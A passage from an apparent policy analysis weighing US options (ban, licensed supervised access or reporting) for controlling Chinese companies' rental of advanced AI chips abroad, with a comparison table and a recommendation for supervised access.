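The two-month estimate understates China's loss. This matters because two months would be little to gain from a policy that upsets five host countries and risks a magnet shortage. Rented chips include many of the newest, which Chinese companies can't legally buy, so they matter disproportionately for large training runs. The same institute expected the rented total to nearly triple during 2027 without new controls. American developers also benefit from better methods, so China would still be further behind them than if it had kept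 its rented chips.

The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that controls will stop China from reaching a particular level of ability. The controls are more likely to delay China, and to keep Chinese developers further behind American ones than they would otherwise be.

### A ban, supervised access or reporting

The United States could ban rentals to companies from named countries, license them and supervise the tenants, or only require providers to report them. FDD Action favours banning access by adversaries. Heim and Egan would vet only the largest renters and refuse any that are companies of concern. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal was mostly a reporting scheme, but it also let officials restrict particular accounts.

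| | Ban for named countries | Licensed, supervised access | Reporting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on Chinese AI training | Largest, if providers obey | Depends on how many licences BIS grants | Very small |
| What US officials learn | Little about tenants that hide | Who rents, how much and roughly what for | Who rents and how much, if the reports are true |
| Room to change course | Can only loosen | Can tighten or loosen for each tenant | Can tighten, but needs a new rule |
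| Cost to host countries | Lose all openly Chinese tenants | Keep approved tenants but accept inspections | Keep their tenants but share data |
| Push towards Chinese chips | Strongest | Moderate | Weakest |
| Risk of retaliation | Highest | Real, as China's response shows | Lowest |
| Main weakness | Gives every Chinese tenant a reason to hide | Needs capable inspectors | Can't stop a dangerous training run |

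A ban would save less work than it seems to. Providers would still have to vet every large customer to find the Chinese ones, and inspectors would still have to look for hidden tenants. Chinese companies would also have no reason to give their real names. Under a licence system, INF Tech can apply openly and perhaps keep its chips, so it risks more by lying.

Reporting costs little and would settle many arguments about how much Chinese firms rent. With it, officials would have known about ByteDance's cluster but would have had no power over it. Reporting alone might have been enough in 2023, but it is hard to defend if rented chips can train models that the US government considers dangerous.

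Supervised access therefore seems the best choice for large rentals, with refusals for blacklisted companies and simple reports for rentals below the threshold. BIS's November rule has the right form, since it requires licences and promises case-by-case review, but its effect will depend on how BIS decides applications. If BIS refuses nearly all of them, Chinese tenants will treat the rule as a ban and start hiding. If it approves them without requiring logs and inspections, it will have created a slow and expensive reporting scheme.
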